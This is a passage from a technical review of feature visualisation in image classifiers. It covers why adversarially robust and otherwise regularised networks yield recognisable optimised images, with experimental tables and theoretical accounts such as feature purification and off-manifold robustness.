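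### Vision transformers

Transformers are harder to visualise than convolutional networks. Zhu and Cangelosi applied their method to ViT-B/16, treating one entry of the patch vectors, summed over all patches, as the equivalent of a channel. They judged by eye that the images were more abstract and diffuse than those from three convolutional networks. VITAL also fails in some cases on another transformer, ViT-L-32. Its images of a scorpion and a water snake do not clearly show either animal.

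The choice of unit may be part of the problem, and no image regulariser can repair that. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) picked the six units that contributed most to a prediction, maximised their sum with MACO, and checked whether the image preserved the features behind the prediction. With raw units, top-1 accuracy was 0.92 for ResNet-50 but only 0.11 for a vision transformer. With features from a sparse autoencoder, the transformer's score rose to 0.99, while ResNet-50's fell to 0.83.

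Yamauchi and colleagues conclude that a transformer's raw units mix several things together, but the 0.11 may partly reflect the sign of the units rather than their meaning. A transformer's final activations can be negative, and a negative activation with a negative weight counts in favour of a class. Maximising such a unit would push the image away from the class. This can't happen in ResNet-50 because the last ReLU prevents negative activations.

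An optimised image can have recognisable content and still be atypical. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) ran gradient ascent through a 40-layer transformer and a model that uses it to predict human brain activity. The images optimised for the brain's face area had face-like features, but their predicted response was about four times that for a photograph of a face.

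### Does the picture come from the network or from the prior?

Engstrom and colleagues object to regularisers on the ground that, once the optimisation includes assumptions about what images should look like, it becomes hard to separate their effect from that of the network. Zhou and colleagues put the point in a formula. Maximising R(x)_i − λP(x) is the same as maximising

exp(R(x)_i) · exp(−λP(x))

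and the second factor acts as a prior probability for images. Total variation, for example, amounts to a belief that smooth images are more likely, whatever the network computes.

In what amounts to a direct test, reported in the supplement to *VITAL*, Görgün and colleagues added images from outside the class to the references without changing the network. With 20 such images, CLIP's accuracy on the generated images fell from 66.6 to 47.3 per cent, while the visualised network still assigned 99.9 per cent of them to the intended class. Since the network's response was almost the same for both sets of generated images, the difference between them comes from the references.

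Engstrom and colleagues also argue that regularisers don't do enough in the representation layer. They reproduce images of a few coordinates of GoogLeNet, an earlier ImageNet classifier, from *Feature Visualization* by Olah and colleagues. The images are attractive, but Olah and colleagues had written that the neurons there "do not seem to correspond to particularly meaningful semantic ideas". Engstrom and colleagues then visualised the first four coordinates of VGG16, which they had judged by eye to be the best of the modern standard networks, using random shifts and rotations as regularisers. The results were clearer than unregularised ones but much harder to recognise than those from their robust network.

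This is weak evidence for a general claim. It consists of a few images with no measurement, and it compares different architectures. VGG16's representation comes from a fully connected layer, not from an average over positions. An unreadable picture also doesn't show that the coordinate is meaningless. Görgün and colleagues visualised the three most relevant penultimate channels of a standard ResNet-50 for each of several classes, and labelled them as zebra stripes, dogs' ears and legs, and groups of fruit. Their method uses information from photographs, so the result isn't conclusive, but it suggests that some of these channels have a consistent theme that plain maximisation doesn't reveal.

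The best reply to the objection about priors applies only to preconditioning, because the other methods change which image counts as best. If x = A·z and A is invertible, every image x corresponds to exactly one z, so R(A·z)_i peaks at the same images as R(x)_i. *Feature Visualization* argues on this basis that the change of variables alters the direction and speed of the steps but not the optima. The argument covers the weighted Fourier transform and the colour matrix, since both are invertible.

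| Method | What the program optimises | Are the optima those of R(x)_i? |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation, norm penalty | Coordinate minus penalty | No |
| Random transformations | Average over transformed copies | No |
| Weighted Fourier, decorrelated colours | Coordinate, in new variables | Yes |
| MACO | Coordinate, over phases only | No, most images are excluded |
| Learned generator | Coordinate, over the generator's images | No, in general |
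| VITAL | Match to reference photographs | No, it does not maximise the coordinate |

Preconditioning leaves the objective unchanged, but it can still change the finished picture, because a search in the new variables can go from the same seed to a different local maximum. Olah and colleagues say they could not tell whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also acts as a regulariser. With all other regularisers off, it seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns.

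Their runs also stopped before converging. Adam changes each variable by roughly 0.05 per step at their settings, so 2,560 steps can move it by about 128 at most. With weights of 1/f, the corresponding wave in the image can change by at most about 128/f. The limit for a wave of frequency 100 is therefore a hundredth of the limit for a wave of frequency 1, which is close to the ratio of their amplitudes in natural photographs. Until the run converges, the change of variables limits fine detail much as a prior would.

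## What changes when the network is adversarially trained?

Santurkar and colleagues changed how the network was trained instead of regularising the optimisation. They kept the plain objective, with no penalty, random transformation or change of variables. They compared a robust, adversarially trained ResNet-50 with a standard ResNet-50 and a standard VGG16, first on Restricted ImageNet, which has nine animal classes, and then on the full ImageNet.

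### The three networks side by side

On Restricted ImageNet, the comparison between the two ResNet-50s is well controlled. Both trained for 110 passes through the data with the same batch size and learning rates, but the robust network trained on images altered by the seven-step attack with a radius of 3. The comparison on the full ImageNet is less well controlled, because the standard networks came pretrained from PyTorch while the robust one followed its own training schedule.

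(The first version of the paper lists a training radius of 3.5 and steps of 0.1, not 0.5, for Restricted ImageNet. Seven such steps cover only 0.7, so that attack would have been much weaker. The batch size differs too, so the two versions may show different networks.)

The visualisations for all three networks started from the same seeds, some noise and some photographs, and ran for the same 200 steps. In the robust network, a recognisable pattern came to dominate the image, such as those Santurkar and colleagues name "stripes" and "red limbs". The images from the standard ResNet-50 hardly differed from their seeds. VGG16 did not produce recognisable features either, so the failure is not specific to the ResNet design. The contrast was the same on both datasets.

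A robust network has 2,048 coordinates and a figure has room for only a few, so it matters how they chose the examples. They picked the seeds at random throughout. For the robust network on Restricted ImageNet, they show both randomly chosen coordinates and selected ones. "Stripes" was a selected coordinate, and "red limbs" a random one. In the first version, the caption for the standard ResNet-50 compares its random coordinates with the robust network's selected ones, which favours the robust network. The fair comparison is with the robust network's random set, which they also describe as meaningful. The captions of the three-network figures mention only "different activations" and give no rule for choosing them.

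Choosing coordinates at random rules out cherry-picking, but a small sample leaves a wide margin of error. If ten random coordinates all gave recognisable images, the share of such coordinates in the whole representation could still be as low as 74 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

### Checks with other seeds and with photographs

Gradient ascent can reach different peaks from different seeds, so a single image could depend heavily on its starting point. Santurkar and colleagues report that each coordinate of the robust network gave the same concept from different seeds, whether the seeds were noise or photographs. This is good evidence that the pattern depends more on the coordinate than on the seed, but only because different coordinates gave different patterns. A network that turned every seed into the same texture, whichever coordinate was maximised, would also give consistent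 results across seeds.

They also compared the optimised images with real ones. For two randomly chosen coordinates of the robust network, they maximised the coordinate from a grey seed, then displayed the three test photographs with the highest values of that coordinate and the three with the lowest. The concept in the optimised image also appeared in the photographs with the highest values.

This check is more important than the first because the photographs did not come from the optimisation. But it is small. It covers two coordinates, about 0.1 per cent of the representation, and the top three photographs are the top 0.03 per cent of the 10,150 images in the Restricted ImageNet test set. The bottom three may be uninformative because the last ReLU prevents negative values. If more than three photographs give exactly zero, the choice among them is arbitrary.

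The make-up of the dataset also makes some matches likely by chance. Of the 203 ImageNet classes that go into Restricted ImageNet, 118 are breeds of dog or close relatives, so about 58 per cent of the test photographs are labelled "dog". Three photographs drawn at random would all be dogs about one time in five. If an optimised image showed a dog's face, three dogs among the top photographs would therefore be only weak evidence that the coordinate represents dogs. Three striped animals would be much stronger evidence for a stripe coordinate.

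Santurkar and colleagues made both checks by eye, on the examples they show. They did not ask independent viewers to match optimised images to photographs, and they report no score for how often the concepts agree.

### The cost in accuracy

The robust networks classify unaltered photographs less accurately. The attack in the last column used 20 steps of size 0.375 within a radius of 3, and increasing this to 100 steps made little difference.

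| Dataset | Network | Unaltered photographs | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | Standard VGG16 | 98.22% | 2.17% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Standard ResNet-50 | 98.01% | 4.74% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Robust ResNet-50 | 92.39% | 81.91% |
| ImageNet | Standard VGG16 | 73.36% | 0.35% |
| ImageNet | Standard ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 0.13% |
| ImageNet | Robust ResNet-50 | 57.90% | 35.16% |

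On Restricted ImageNet, adversarial training lowers accuracy by 5.6 points, which nearly quadruples the error rate, from 1.99 to 7.61 per cent. A program that always answered "dog" would score 58 per cent on this dataset, which is the baseline for judging the high accuracies in that half of the table.

The pictures show the coordinates of the robust network, which is a different classifier from the standard one and less accurate. Coordinate 1,317 of one network has no particular relation to coordinate 1,317 of the other. A researcher therefore can't understand an existing standard network by training a robust one and looking at that instead.

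### Matching a whole representation

The same contrast appears when the optimisation targets all 2,048 coordinates at once. In a standard network, as the experiment with two photographs showed, an image can be changed to have nearly the same representation as another while still looking like itself. Santurkar and colleagues ran the same search on robust networks, with 10,000 steps of length 1, and the image came to resemble the target in its main content. This worked when the search started from noise or from unrelated photographs. It also worked for targets unlike anything in the training data, such as structured random patterns and trucks from CIFAR-10, which belong to none of the nine animal classes. The match is approximate because 2,048 numbers cannot identify one image among all those with 150,528 pixel values. Different images with the same representation must therefore exist for robust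 networks too, but gradient descent from these seeds no longer found pairs with obviously different content.

### A replication with cheaper training

Adversarial training is slow because each weight update requires several extra gradients. In *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020) tested whether a single attack step per image is enough. They trained a ResNet-50 on Restricted ImageNet with a perturbation radius of 3, as in the original comparison.

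The attack starts from a random point within the radius of 3, takes one step of 4.5 along the unit gradient, and scales any total change longer than 3 back to that length. With 150,528 dimensions, the random starting change almost always has a length of nearly 3 and is usually almost at right angles to the gradient. The change after the step then has length √(3² + 4.5²), or about 5.4. Scaling it back leaves a component of about 2.5 along the gradient and 1.7 along the random direction, so the final change is still mostly along the gradient.

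Goodwin and colleagues then maximised randomly sampled coordinates, starting from noise and from photographs. The standard network produced noise-like images, while the network with one-step adversarial training produced distinct, often recognisable patterns, which they judged "slightly less complex" than those from seven-step training. On two graphics processors, standard training took 17.7 hours and one-step training took 39.8 hours. The seven-step run did not finish, so they estimated that it would take 127.5 hours. The one-step network was more accurate than the seven-step one under weak attacks and less accurate under strong ones.

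Only part of this is an independent replication. The seven-step network on Restricted ImageNet came ready-trained from Santurkar and colleagues, so its images add no new evidence. A different team trained new standard and one-step networks, but used MadryLab's library, so the shared code could still have affected the results. The results do show that the recognisable patterns still appear after a new training run with a cruder attack.

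### How much robustness is enough?

The ImageNet results suggest that a network can give recognisable images without resisting most attacks, since the robust ResNet-50 classified only 35 per cent of attacked photographs correctly. Several later experiments varied the training radius, but they studied gradients and images for whole classes. Classes combine many coordinates, so these experiments give only indirect evidence about single coordinates.

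In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with four small radii. Here the radius is the most that any single pixel value can change, on a scale where 1/255 is one brightness level.

| Training radius | Unaltered photographs | Attack of 4/255 | Attack of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 90.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
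| 1/255 | 90.95% | 34.33% | 4.53% |
| 2/255 | 90.88% | 50.76% | 14.41% |
| 4/255 | 89.79% | 61.28% | 27.30% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 73.99% | 47.37% |

Adversarial training with a radius of one brightness level did not reduce accuracy and gave almost no protection against the strongest attack in the table. Yet the input gradients of that network already followed the objects in the photographs, whereas the standard network's gradients looked like noise. Aggarwal and colleagues also made large changes to photographs, up to 32/255 per pixel value, in the direction that raised the network's error. This produced noise with the standard network, but with the adversarially trained networks it often turned a cat into something like a dog, and a frog into something like a deer. They found similar changes with a ResNet-50 trained on Restricted ImageNet.

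These are again judgements by eye, but one of the paper's measurements is consistent with them. The researchers trained ResNet-50s to recognise bird species and used the networks' internal grids to draw a box around the bird. The box overlapped the correct one well enough in 60 per cent of photographs for the standard network, 78 per cent for the network trained with the smallest of three radii, and 70 per cent for the one trained with the largest.

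An even smaller radius had a visible effect on ImageNet. In *MAGIC*, Rouhsedaghat, Kuo and colleagues (2023) built an image editor around a ResNet-50 trained with an L2 radius of 0.05, a sixtieth of the radius in the original comparison. A change of that size, spread evenly over the image, would alter each pixel value by about a thirtieth of one brightness level. They found that the gradients began to follow edges in the photographs as soon as the radius rose slightly above zero. At a radius of 5, the gradients followed only coarse edges, and images made with strongly robust networks looked blurred and lost detail.

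Rouhsedaghat and colleagues measured the benefit by replacing the standard ResNet-50 in an existing editor with the weakly robust one. FID improved from 75.90 to 60.99 on images of objects but worsened slightly, from 79.14 to 82.11, on scenes. The editor also uses several regularisers, which presumably do some of what would otherwise require a larger radius, and it needs an accurate classifier, which favours a small radius. The value of 0.05, which they did not tune, therefore doesn't indicate the best radius for unregularised maximisation.

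Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, replaced the judgement by eye with a number. They compared a classifier's input gradient with the score, ∇ log p(x | y), which is the direction in which a small change makes image x more probable as an example of class y. A diffusion model supplies an estimate of it:

score ≈ (D(x, σ) − x) / σ²

where D(x, σ) is the model's denoised version of x for noise of strength σ. The similarity between gradient and score came from LPIPS, a measure based on the activations of AlexNet that agrees fairly well with human judgements.

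On CIFAR-10, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18s at many levels of robustness, with ten random initialisations. The similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level, then fell. Beyond that level, the networks became insensitive even to changes that turn one realistic image into another, and their accuracy dropped steeply. The same rise and fall appeared with adversarial training, with a penalty on the size of the input gradient, and with randomised smoothing, which makes a network robust by averaging over random noise. Adversarial training is therefore not the only way to get these gradients.

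On full-size ImageNet, with ready-trained robust networks, the similarity increased with robustness. The decline appeared again on a 64-by-64-pixel version of ImageNet, with excessively robust networks trained for the study. All these measurements concern the gradient at a single image. A visualisation follows 200 gradients in a row, most of them at images far from any photograph, so a radius that gives a good first gradient may not give the best final picture.

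### CLIP, DINO and newer architectures

Later work extends the contrast to networks that did not learn from class labels. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, started from ready-trained CLIP networks and from DINO, an image network that learns without labels or captions. They then gave them two further passes of adversarial training. One of their methods, FARE, minimises

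max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 4/255 of ‖φ_orig(x) − φ(x + δ)‖₂²

where φ_orig is the original network, φ is the one in training, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel value. The training penalises the new network when an attacked photograph gets a representation far from the one the original network gave the clean photograph. It uses no labels.

They tested the networks by matching a whole representation, as Santurkar and colleagues had. Starting from a grey image with faint noise, they used 500 steps of gradient ascent to maximise the cosine similarity, cos(φ(x̂), φ(x)), between the representation of the new image x̂ and that of a photograph x. The original CLIP produced only noise. The images from the robust versions reproduced the photograph's subject, colours and layout, and sometimes small details such as lettering, from a representation of only 640 numbers. Different noise seeds produced images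 that differed mainly by a small shift or a mirror reflection.

The effect appeared in more than one architecture. The clearest images came from ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. The robust DINO, a vision transformer, also reproduced the photograph's features, but its images often showed a grid of square patches, probably because the transformer cuts its input into squares.

Croce and colleagues also compared the networks without relying on human viewers. They reconstructed 100 photographs with each network and used the other networks to measure how similar the reconstructions were to the photographs. Whether measured with the original or the robust DINO, similarity was higher for robust CLIP's reconstructions than for the original CLIP's. Robust DINO's reconstructions likewise scored higher than the original DINO's when measured with the CLIP networks. This is stronger evidence than a few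 chosen examples, because the original DINO had no adversarial training and differs in architecture and pre-training method from the CLIP network that made the images.

Distances between the robust representations also match human judgements of image similarity more closely. In one test, people chose which of two images looked more like a third, and models were scored on how often the distances between their representations gave the same answer. Adversarial training raised one CLIP transformer's score from 85.1 to 91.1 per cent, and DINO's from 90.2 to 90.9. In a more distant parallel from neuroscience, *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) reports that programs that predict representations from brain scans did better on two datasets when the target was an adversarially trained CLIP instead of the standard one.

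The contrast in the CLIP experiments needs qualifying, because the optimisation kept the image within an L2 distance of 100 from its seed. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that this limit acts as a regulariser. Unlike the radius of 1,000 in the original comparison, it is small enough to matter, since an image that starts at mid-grey could otherwise move up to 194. But the limit was the same for both kinds of network, so it can't explain the difference between them.

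Regularisation narrowed the gap between the original and robust CLIP models in a related test, where Croce and colleagues optimised images to match a text prompt. Plain optimisation again gave mostly noise with the original CLIP and recognisable subjects with the robust versions. When they averaged over 32 randomly altered views of the image at every step, the original CLIP produced readable images too, although those from the robust versions were still better and had much less high-frequency noise.

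## Why would robustness make the images recognisable?

Adversarial training penalises a network for wrong answers on slightly altered photographs, but doesn't reward it for producing recognisable images. Yet plain gradient ascent produces stripes on a network trained this way and grain on a standard one. There are several explanations, but none has been proved for a deep network trained on photographs.

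### The invariance argument

Engstrom and colleagues describe robustness as a prior, an assumption about features that training builds into the network. They compare it to convolution, which builds in the assumption that an object stays the same when it moves across the picture. People see no difference between a photograph and a copy a tiny L2 distance away. A network that must give both the same label cannot rely on patterns that such a small change would flip, so it shares one more invariance with human vision.

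The argument requires that standard networks do rely on such patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, make this precise for a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f from images to numbers, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. It can meet either or both of two conditions:

useful: E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

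robustly useful: E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful but non-robust feature meets only the first. Standard training treats both kinds alike, because both lower the average error.

To test whether such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, and then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled throughout. When the wrong classes were random, a new network trained on this set still classified 63.3 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. Training on the original data gave 95.3 per cent, and guessing would give 10 per cent. Traces of visible features in the alterations may account for a little of this accuracy. They can't explain the 43.7 per cent accuracy in a second version, where all images of a class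 got the same wrong label, so that relying on their visible content would lead the network to the wrong answer.

They also built the opposite dataset. They started with unrelated images and altered each one so that its representation in a robust network matched that of a training image. Standard training on the altered images gave a network with good accuracy even under attack. When the representations came from a standard network instead, the resulting network had almost no robustness.

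Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples can have other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for those that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights rather than features of the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are truly useful. If they were, it argues, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. This dispute matters less for visualisation than for the theory of adversarial examples. A faint pattern that raises a coordinate spoils the picture whether or not it helps to classify new photographs, and if it changes the label, adversarial training penalises it in either case.

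### A linear example

Suppose an image consists of two numbers. The first measures something visible, such as the contrast of a stripe, and has mean 2y and standard deviation 1. The second measures a faint pattern and has mean 0.1y and standard deviation 0.01. A linear classifier outputs the sign of w · x.

If the noise is Gaussian and independent, the most accurate weights are proportional to the mean divided by the variance. That gives 2/1 = 2 for the visible direction and 0.1/0.0001 = 1,000 for the faint one. The input gradient of w · x is w, so a step of length 1 along it raises the score by about 1,000. The step changes the faint number by almost 1 but the visible number by only 0.002, so the stripe hardly changes.

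The faint pattern earns this weight. Its mean lies ten standard deviations from zero, while the visible one's lies only two. But an attacker who can move the image by up to ε does the most damage by moving straight against the weights, which leaves a worst-case margin of

y(w · x) − ε‖w‖₂

A negative margin means a wrong answer. The table shows the averages for ε = 0.5.

| Weights (visible, faint) | Margin, unaltered | Margin, worst case | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, under attack |
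|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.1 | −0.4 | 100% | 0% |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1.5 | 97.7% | 93.3% |
| (2, 1000), standard | 104 | −396 | 100% | 0% |
| (1, 0.2), best under attack | 2.02 | 1.51 | 97.8% | 93.4% |

The classifier that performs best under attack still uses the faint pattern a little, but its gradient points almost entirely along the visible direction. Relying less on the faint pattern also lowers its accuracy on unaltered images by about two percentage points, a smaller version of the drop seen on ImageNet.

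Ilyas and colleagues prove a general version for two Gaussian classes. Adversarial training learns the correct means but exaggerates the variances. Where the true variance is v, the trained classifier acts as if it were

v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4)

where λ falls as the training radius grows. With λ = 10, the variance of the faint pattern rises from 0.0001 to about 0.103, and that of the visible one only from 1 to 1.19. The weights become 0.97 and 1.68, so the faint pattern loses its 500-fold advantage.

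### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that the direction with the large mean is the visible one, but nothing in the calculation involves human vision. L2 distance is a crude guide to what people notice, since a slight change of brightness over the whole picture can be hard to see yet larger in L2 distance than an obvious small, sharp detail. The example also makes only the classifier's final score robust, whereas feature visualisation maximises one coordinate of the representation. In principle, a coordinate of a robust network could still respond to faint patterns if other coordinates cancelled the effect on the class scores.

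The largest gap in this explanation is that training constrains a deep network's gradient only close to the photographs, while a visualisation can move far from them. A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so whatever training does to it near the photographs holds at any distance. A deep network's gradient changes from image to image, so the effect of training may not extend that far.

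Engstrom and colleagues state that the effect is global. To support this, they matched whole representations again, but limited how far the image could move from its starting point. Hardly any movement was needed to match the target in the standard network, while the robust network's representation came close only when the limit was much larger than the training radius. This result shows how far the effect extends, but does not explain why it occurs.

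The usual approximation does not explain it either. For a small radius, the worst-case loss is roughly

L(x) + ε‖∇L(x)‖₂

so adversarial training acts as a penalty on the length of the input gradient. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) derives a penalty of this kind for two-layer ReLU networks of unlimited width, as the radius shrinks to zero. When the attack limits the largest change to any pixel value, the penalty falls on the sum of the absolute gradient entries, which favours gradients with few large entries. That fits the sparse gradient maps of networks trained against such attacks. With L2 attacks the penalty is the ordinary length, which has no such preference, and in both cases the result describes the gradient only at the training data.

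A 1-Lipschitz network is designed so that |f(x) − f(x′)| is at most ‖x − x′‖₂ for every pair of images, however far apart, so a score can rise by 10 only if the image moves by at least 10. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that such networks, trained with a loss based on optimal transport, also give convincing feature visualisations. The constraint limits the size of the gradient, but it doesn't explain why the gradient's direction should look like anything recognisable.

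### Feature purification

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, offer a theory of what happens to the weights. They model an image as a sparse combination of patterns from a dictionary:

x = Mz + ξ

The columns of M are d patterns at right angles to each other, ξ is noise, and only about k of the d entries of z differ from zero. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of those entries. They prove that standard training of a two-layer ReLU network on such data gives many neurons weights of roughly the form

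w ≈ M_j + (k/d) · Σ ± M_j′

where the sum runs over all the other patterns. Each neuron thus learns one clean pattern plus a small amount of everything else, which they call a dense mixture.

An ordinary image contains few patterns, so it barely activates the mixture, while a change that contains a little of every pattern activates it strongly. If d = 10,000 and k = 28, and we ignore constants and logarithms, the mixture's response to an ordinary image is at most k/d, or 0.0028, per unit of image length. Its response to a change along its own direction is k/√d, or 0.28, which is a hundred times as much.

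Gradient descent produces the mixture by adding to the weights, at each step, a little of the direction that correlates with the label on average, which is a blend of all the patterns. This happens even in a network that starts with perfectly clean patterns. Because the mixture does almost no harm on ordinary images, standard training doesn't remove it, however much data there is. Adversarial examples activate the mixture, so adversarial training removes it, and this changes the weights by only a small fraction.

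This theory suggests why the effect extends to images far from the training data. In a two-layer ReLU network, the input gradient at any image is a sum of the weights of the active neurons. With 28 active neurons, the clean patterns point in different directions and add up to a length of about √28, or 5, while the mixtures all point the same way and add up to about 28 × 0.28, or 8. Removing the mixtures from the weights therefore cleans the gradient at every image. Allen-Zhu and Li's theorems concern accuracy, so this explanation of visualisation goes beyond what they prove.

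The proof relies on strong assumptions: the patterns occur independently of each other, the network has two layers and fixed output weights, its biases grow on a preset schedule, and adversarial training starts from a network that has already had standard training. Experiments on CIFAR-10 give the idea some support in deeper networks. Adversarial training raised a ResNet-34's accuracy under attack from zero to more than 42 per cent, while most neurons' weights stayed close to their earlier values. In visualisations of deeper layers, a feature that had shown a car overlaid with other patterns showed only the car after adversarial training.

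Ilyas and colleagues treat non-robust features as separate features, which means a standard network may have coordinates that correspond to nothing a person could recognise. Allen-Zhu and Li's account implies that the standard network already contains the recognisable pattern, obscured by contamination. The zebra stripes and dogs' ears that *VITAL* recovered from a standard ResNet-50 fit Allen-Zhu and Li's account better, though the method borrowed information from photographs.

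### Do other kinds of robustness have the same effect?

Researchers say that a network has perceptually aligned gradients if following its input gradient changes an image in ways that make sense to people. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested whether this requires adversarial training. They used randomised smoothing, which replaces a network f by its average over random noise:

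f_σ(x) = E[ f(x + noise) ], with noise of standard deviation σ

This guarantees that the prediction stays constant within some distance of x. Their network was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs with added noise of σ = 0.5. They started from randomly chosen photographs and maximised the average logit of a randomly chosen target class within an L2 distance of 40, estimating each gradient from 20 noisy copies of the image. The results resembled the target class, as did those from an adversarially trained network, while a standard network only made the photograph grainier. The images often lacked overall coherence. For example, one solar dish was made of several overlapping dishes. With σ = 0.25 the features were scattered about the picture, and with σ = 1 they tended to form a single object.

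Noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 194 on images of this size, so a smoothed network has averaged over regions far wider than a radius of 3. But some of the improvement may come from the averaging during visualisation rather than the trained weights. Averaging over noisy copies at every step is also a regulariser of the same form as random transformations, and averaging over altered views was enough to make even the original CLIP produce readable images. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) shows that training with Gaussian noise contains a hidden objective that aligns the network's gradients with those of the data distribution.

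The effect also appears in segmentation networks, which label every pixel rather than the whole image. In *Adversarially Robust Segmentation Models Learn Perceptually-aligned Gradients* (2022), a standard network under attack labelled 20.5 per cent of pixels correctly, while an adversarially trained one labelled 80.4 per cent correctly. Gradient steps using the robust network also filled in missing parts of photographs plausibly.

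### Off-manifold robustness

Srinivas and colleagues give a geometric explanation. They assume that natural images lie on a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all pixel values. A small change to a photograph then has one part along the surface, which leads to other natural images, and another at right angles to it, which leads to images that do not look natural. A network is off-manifold robust if its output changes little in response to the second part compared with its response to changes in general.

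They prove that, for very small Gaussian noise, the share of a network's sensitivity that lies off the manifold equals

‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²

where g is the input gradient and g_off its off-manifold part. This is close to a restatement, because the gradient is by definition the sensitivity to small changes. Their second theorem says more. The best possible classifier has gradients that lie along the manifold, and only along those directions that carry information about the label. In a task where the background is unrelated to the label, its gradient would ignore the background.

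Although the attacks in adversarial training treat all directions alike, Srinivas and colleagues argue that training first removes sensitivity off the manifold, because removing it doesn't raise the ordinary loss. Reducing sensitivity along the manifold does raise the loss, because the network needs that sensitivity to tell a cat from a dog.

They tested the prediction on CIFAR-10, using an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to estimate the 128 on-manifold directions, out of 3,072, at each image. A random gradient would have about 4 per cent of its squared length in those directions. With little or no robust training, ResNet-18s were more sensitive off the manifold than on it. More robust training steadily reduced off-manifold sensitivity, while on-manifold sensitivity stayed about constant. Past a certain point, on-manifold sensitivity fell too, along with accuracy.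 This explains why they found that gradient quality rose and then fell as robustness increased. In another test, they placed the letter A above or below each handwritten digit. Both networks tolerated noise on the letter better than noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for the robust network.

Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training leads to off-manifold robustness. Their theory also describes gradients at or near natural images. Noise is far from the image manifold, so the theory explains little about the first steps of a visualisation that starts from noise.

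Independent evidence suggests that these gradients carry information about natural images. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) used a classifier's gradients to steer a diffusion model towards a class. Human raters compared pairs of images made with the same class and random seed, and clearly preferred those steered by a robust classifier. The same property can also weaken privacy. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) studied attacks that reconstruct private training data, and found that the gradients available to the attacker were generally more recognisable when the network was more robust.

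### Do aligned gradients make a network robust?

If alignment and robustness were two sides of one property, training for alignment alone should produce robustness. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this without showing the network any altered images. They added a term to the ordinary loss:

loss + λ · Σ_c [ 1 − cos( ∇s_c(x), g(x, c) ) ]

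where s_c is the score of class c and g(x, c) is a direction that ought to make x look more like class c. Three versions of g were simple differences between x and a representative of the class. The fourth came from a diffusion model. They report accuracy under two attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Source of the target direction | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 0.00% | 0.00% |
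| One arbitrary image of the class | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Average image of the class | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Nearest image of the class | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Diffusion model | 55.39% | 23.97% |

Even the crude targets made a large difference, and the most principled one worked best. Adding the term to existing adversarial training methods improved robustness by up to 2.24 per cent against familiar attacks and 5.25 per cent against unfamiliar ones.

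Alignment therefore promotes robustness but does not guarantee much of it. The network that Aggarwal and colleagues trained with the smallest radius had aligned gradients but almost no protection against strong attacks.

### Classifiers as energy functions

Another group of explanations treats the classifier as an unintended model of what images look like. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) reinterprets the logits s_y(x) as defining a joint probability of images and labels:

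p(x, y) = exp(s_y(x)) / Z

where Z is a constant. The matching energy of an image, −log Σ_y exp(s_y(x)), is low for probable images. On this reading, the gradient of a logit is the gradient of log p(x | y), so raising the logit should make the image a more probable example of its class.

An energy-based model learns by generating images that the current network rates as probable, then changing the weights so that it rates them lower relative to real data. The 2019 paper notes the similarity to adversarial training. Both methods use gradient steps on an image to activate a high-level unit, then adjust the weights to reduce the image's effect on that unit. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) uses this view to explain image generation and to derive a better generation algorithm. *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative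 Modelling* (2022) combines the two kinds of training on CIFAR-10 and obtains better images than either a robust classifier or a joint energy-based model alone. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) seeks to balance accuracy, robustness and image generation in one network.

The similarity is not a derivation. Adding the same function h(x) to all the logits leaves every class probability unchanged, and therefore both the standard and the adversarial loss, but it can change the energy and the gradient of each logit arbitrarily. The adversarial loss by itself therefore does not force the logits to describe the distribution of images. Something else, such as the architecture or how gradient descent finds solutions, must select a harmless h. The account also concerns logits, and a single coordinate has no such interpretation as a probability.

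### Equally robust networks can differ

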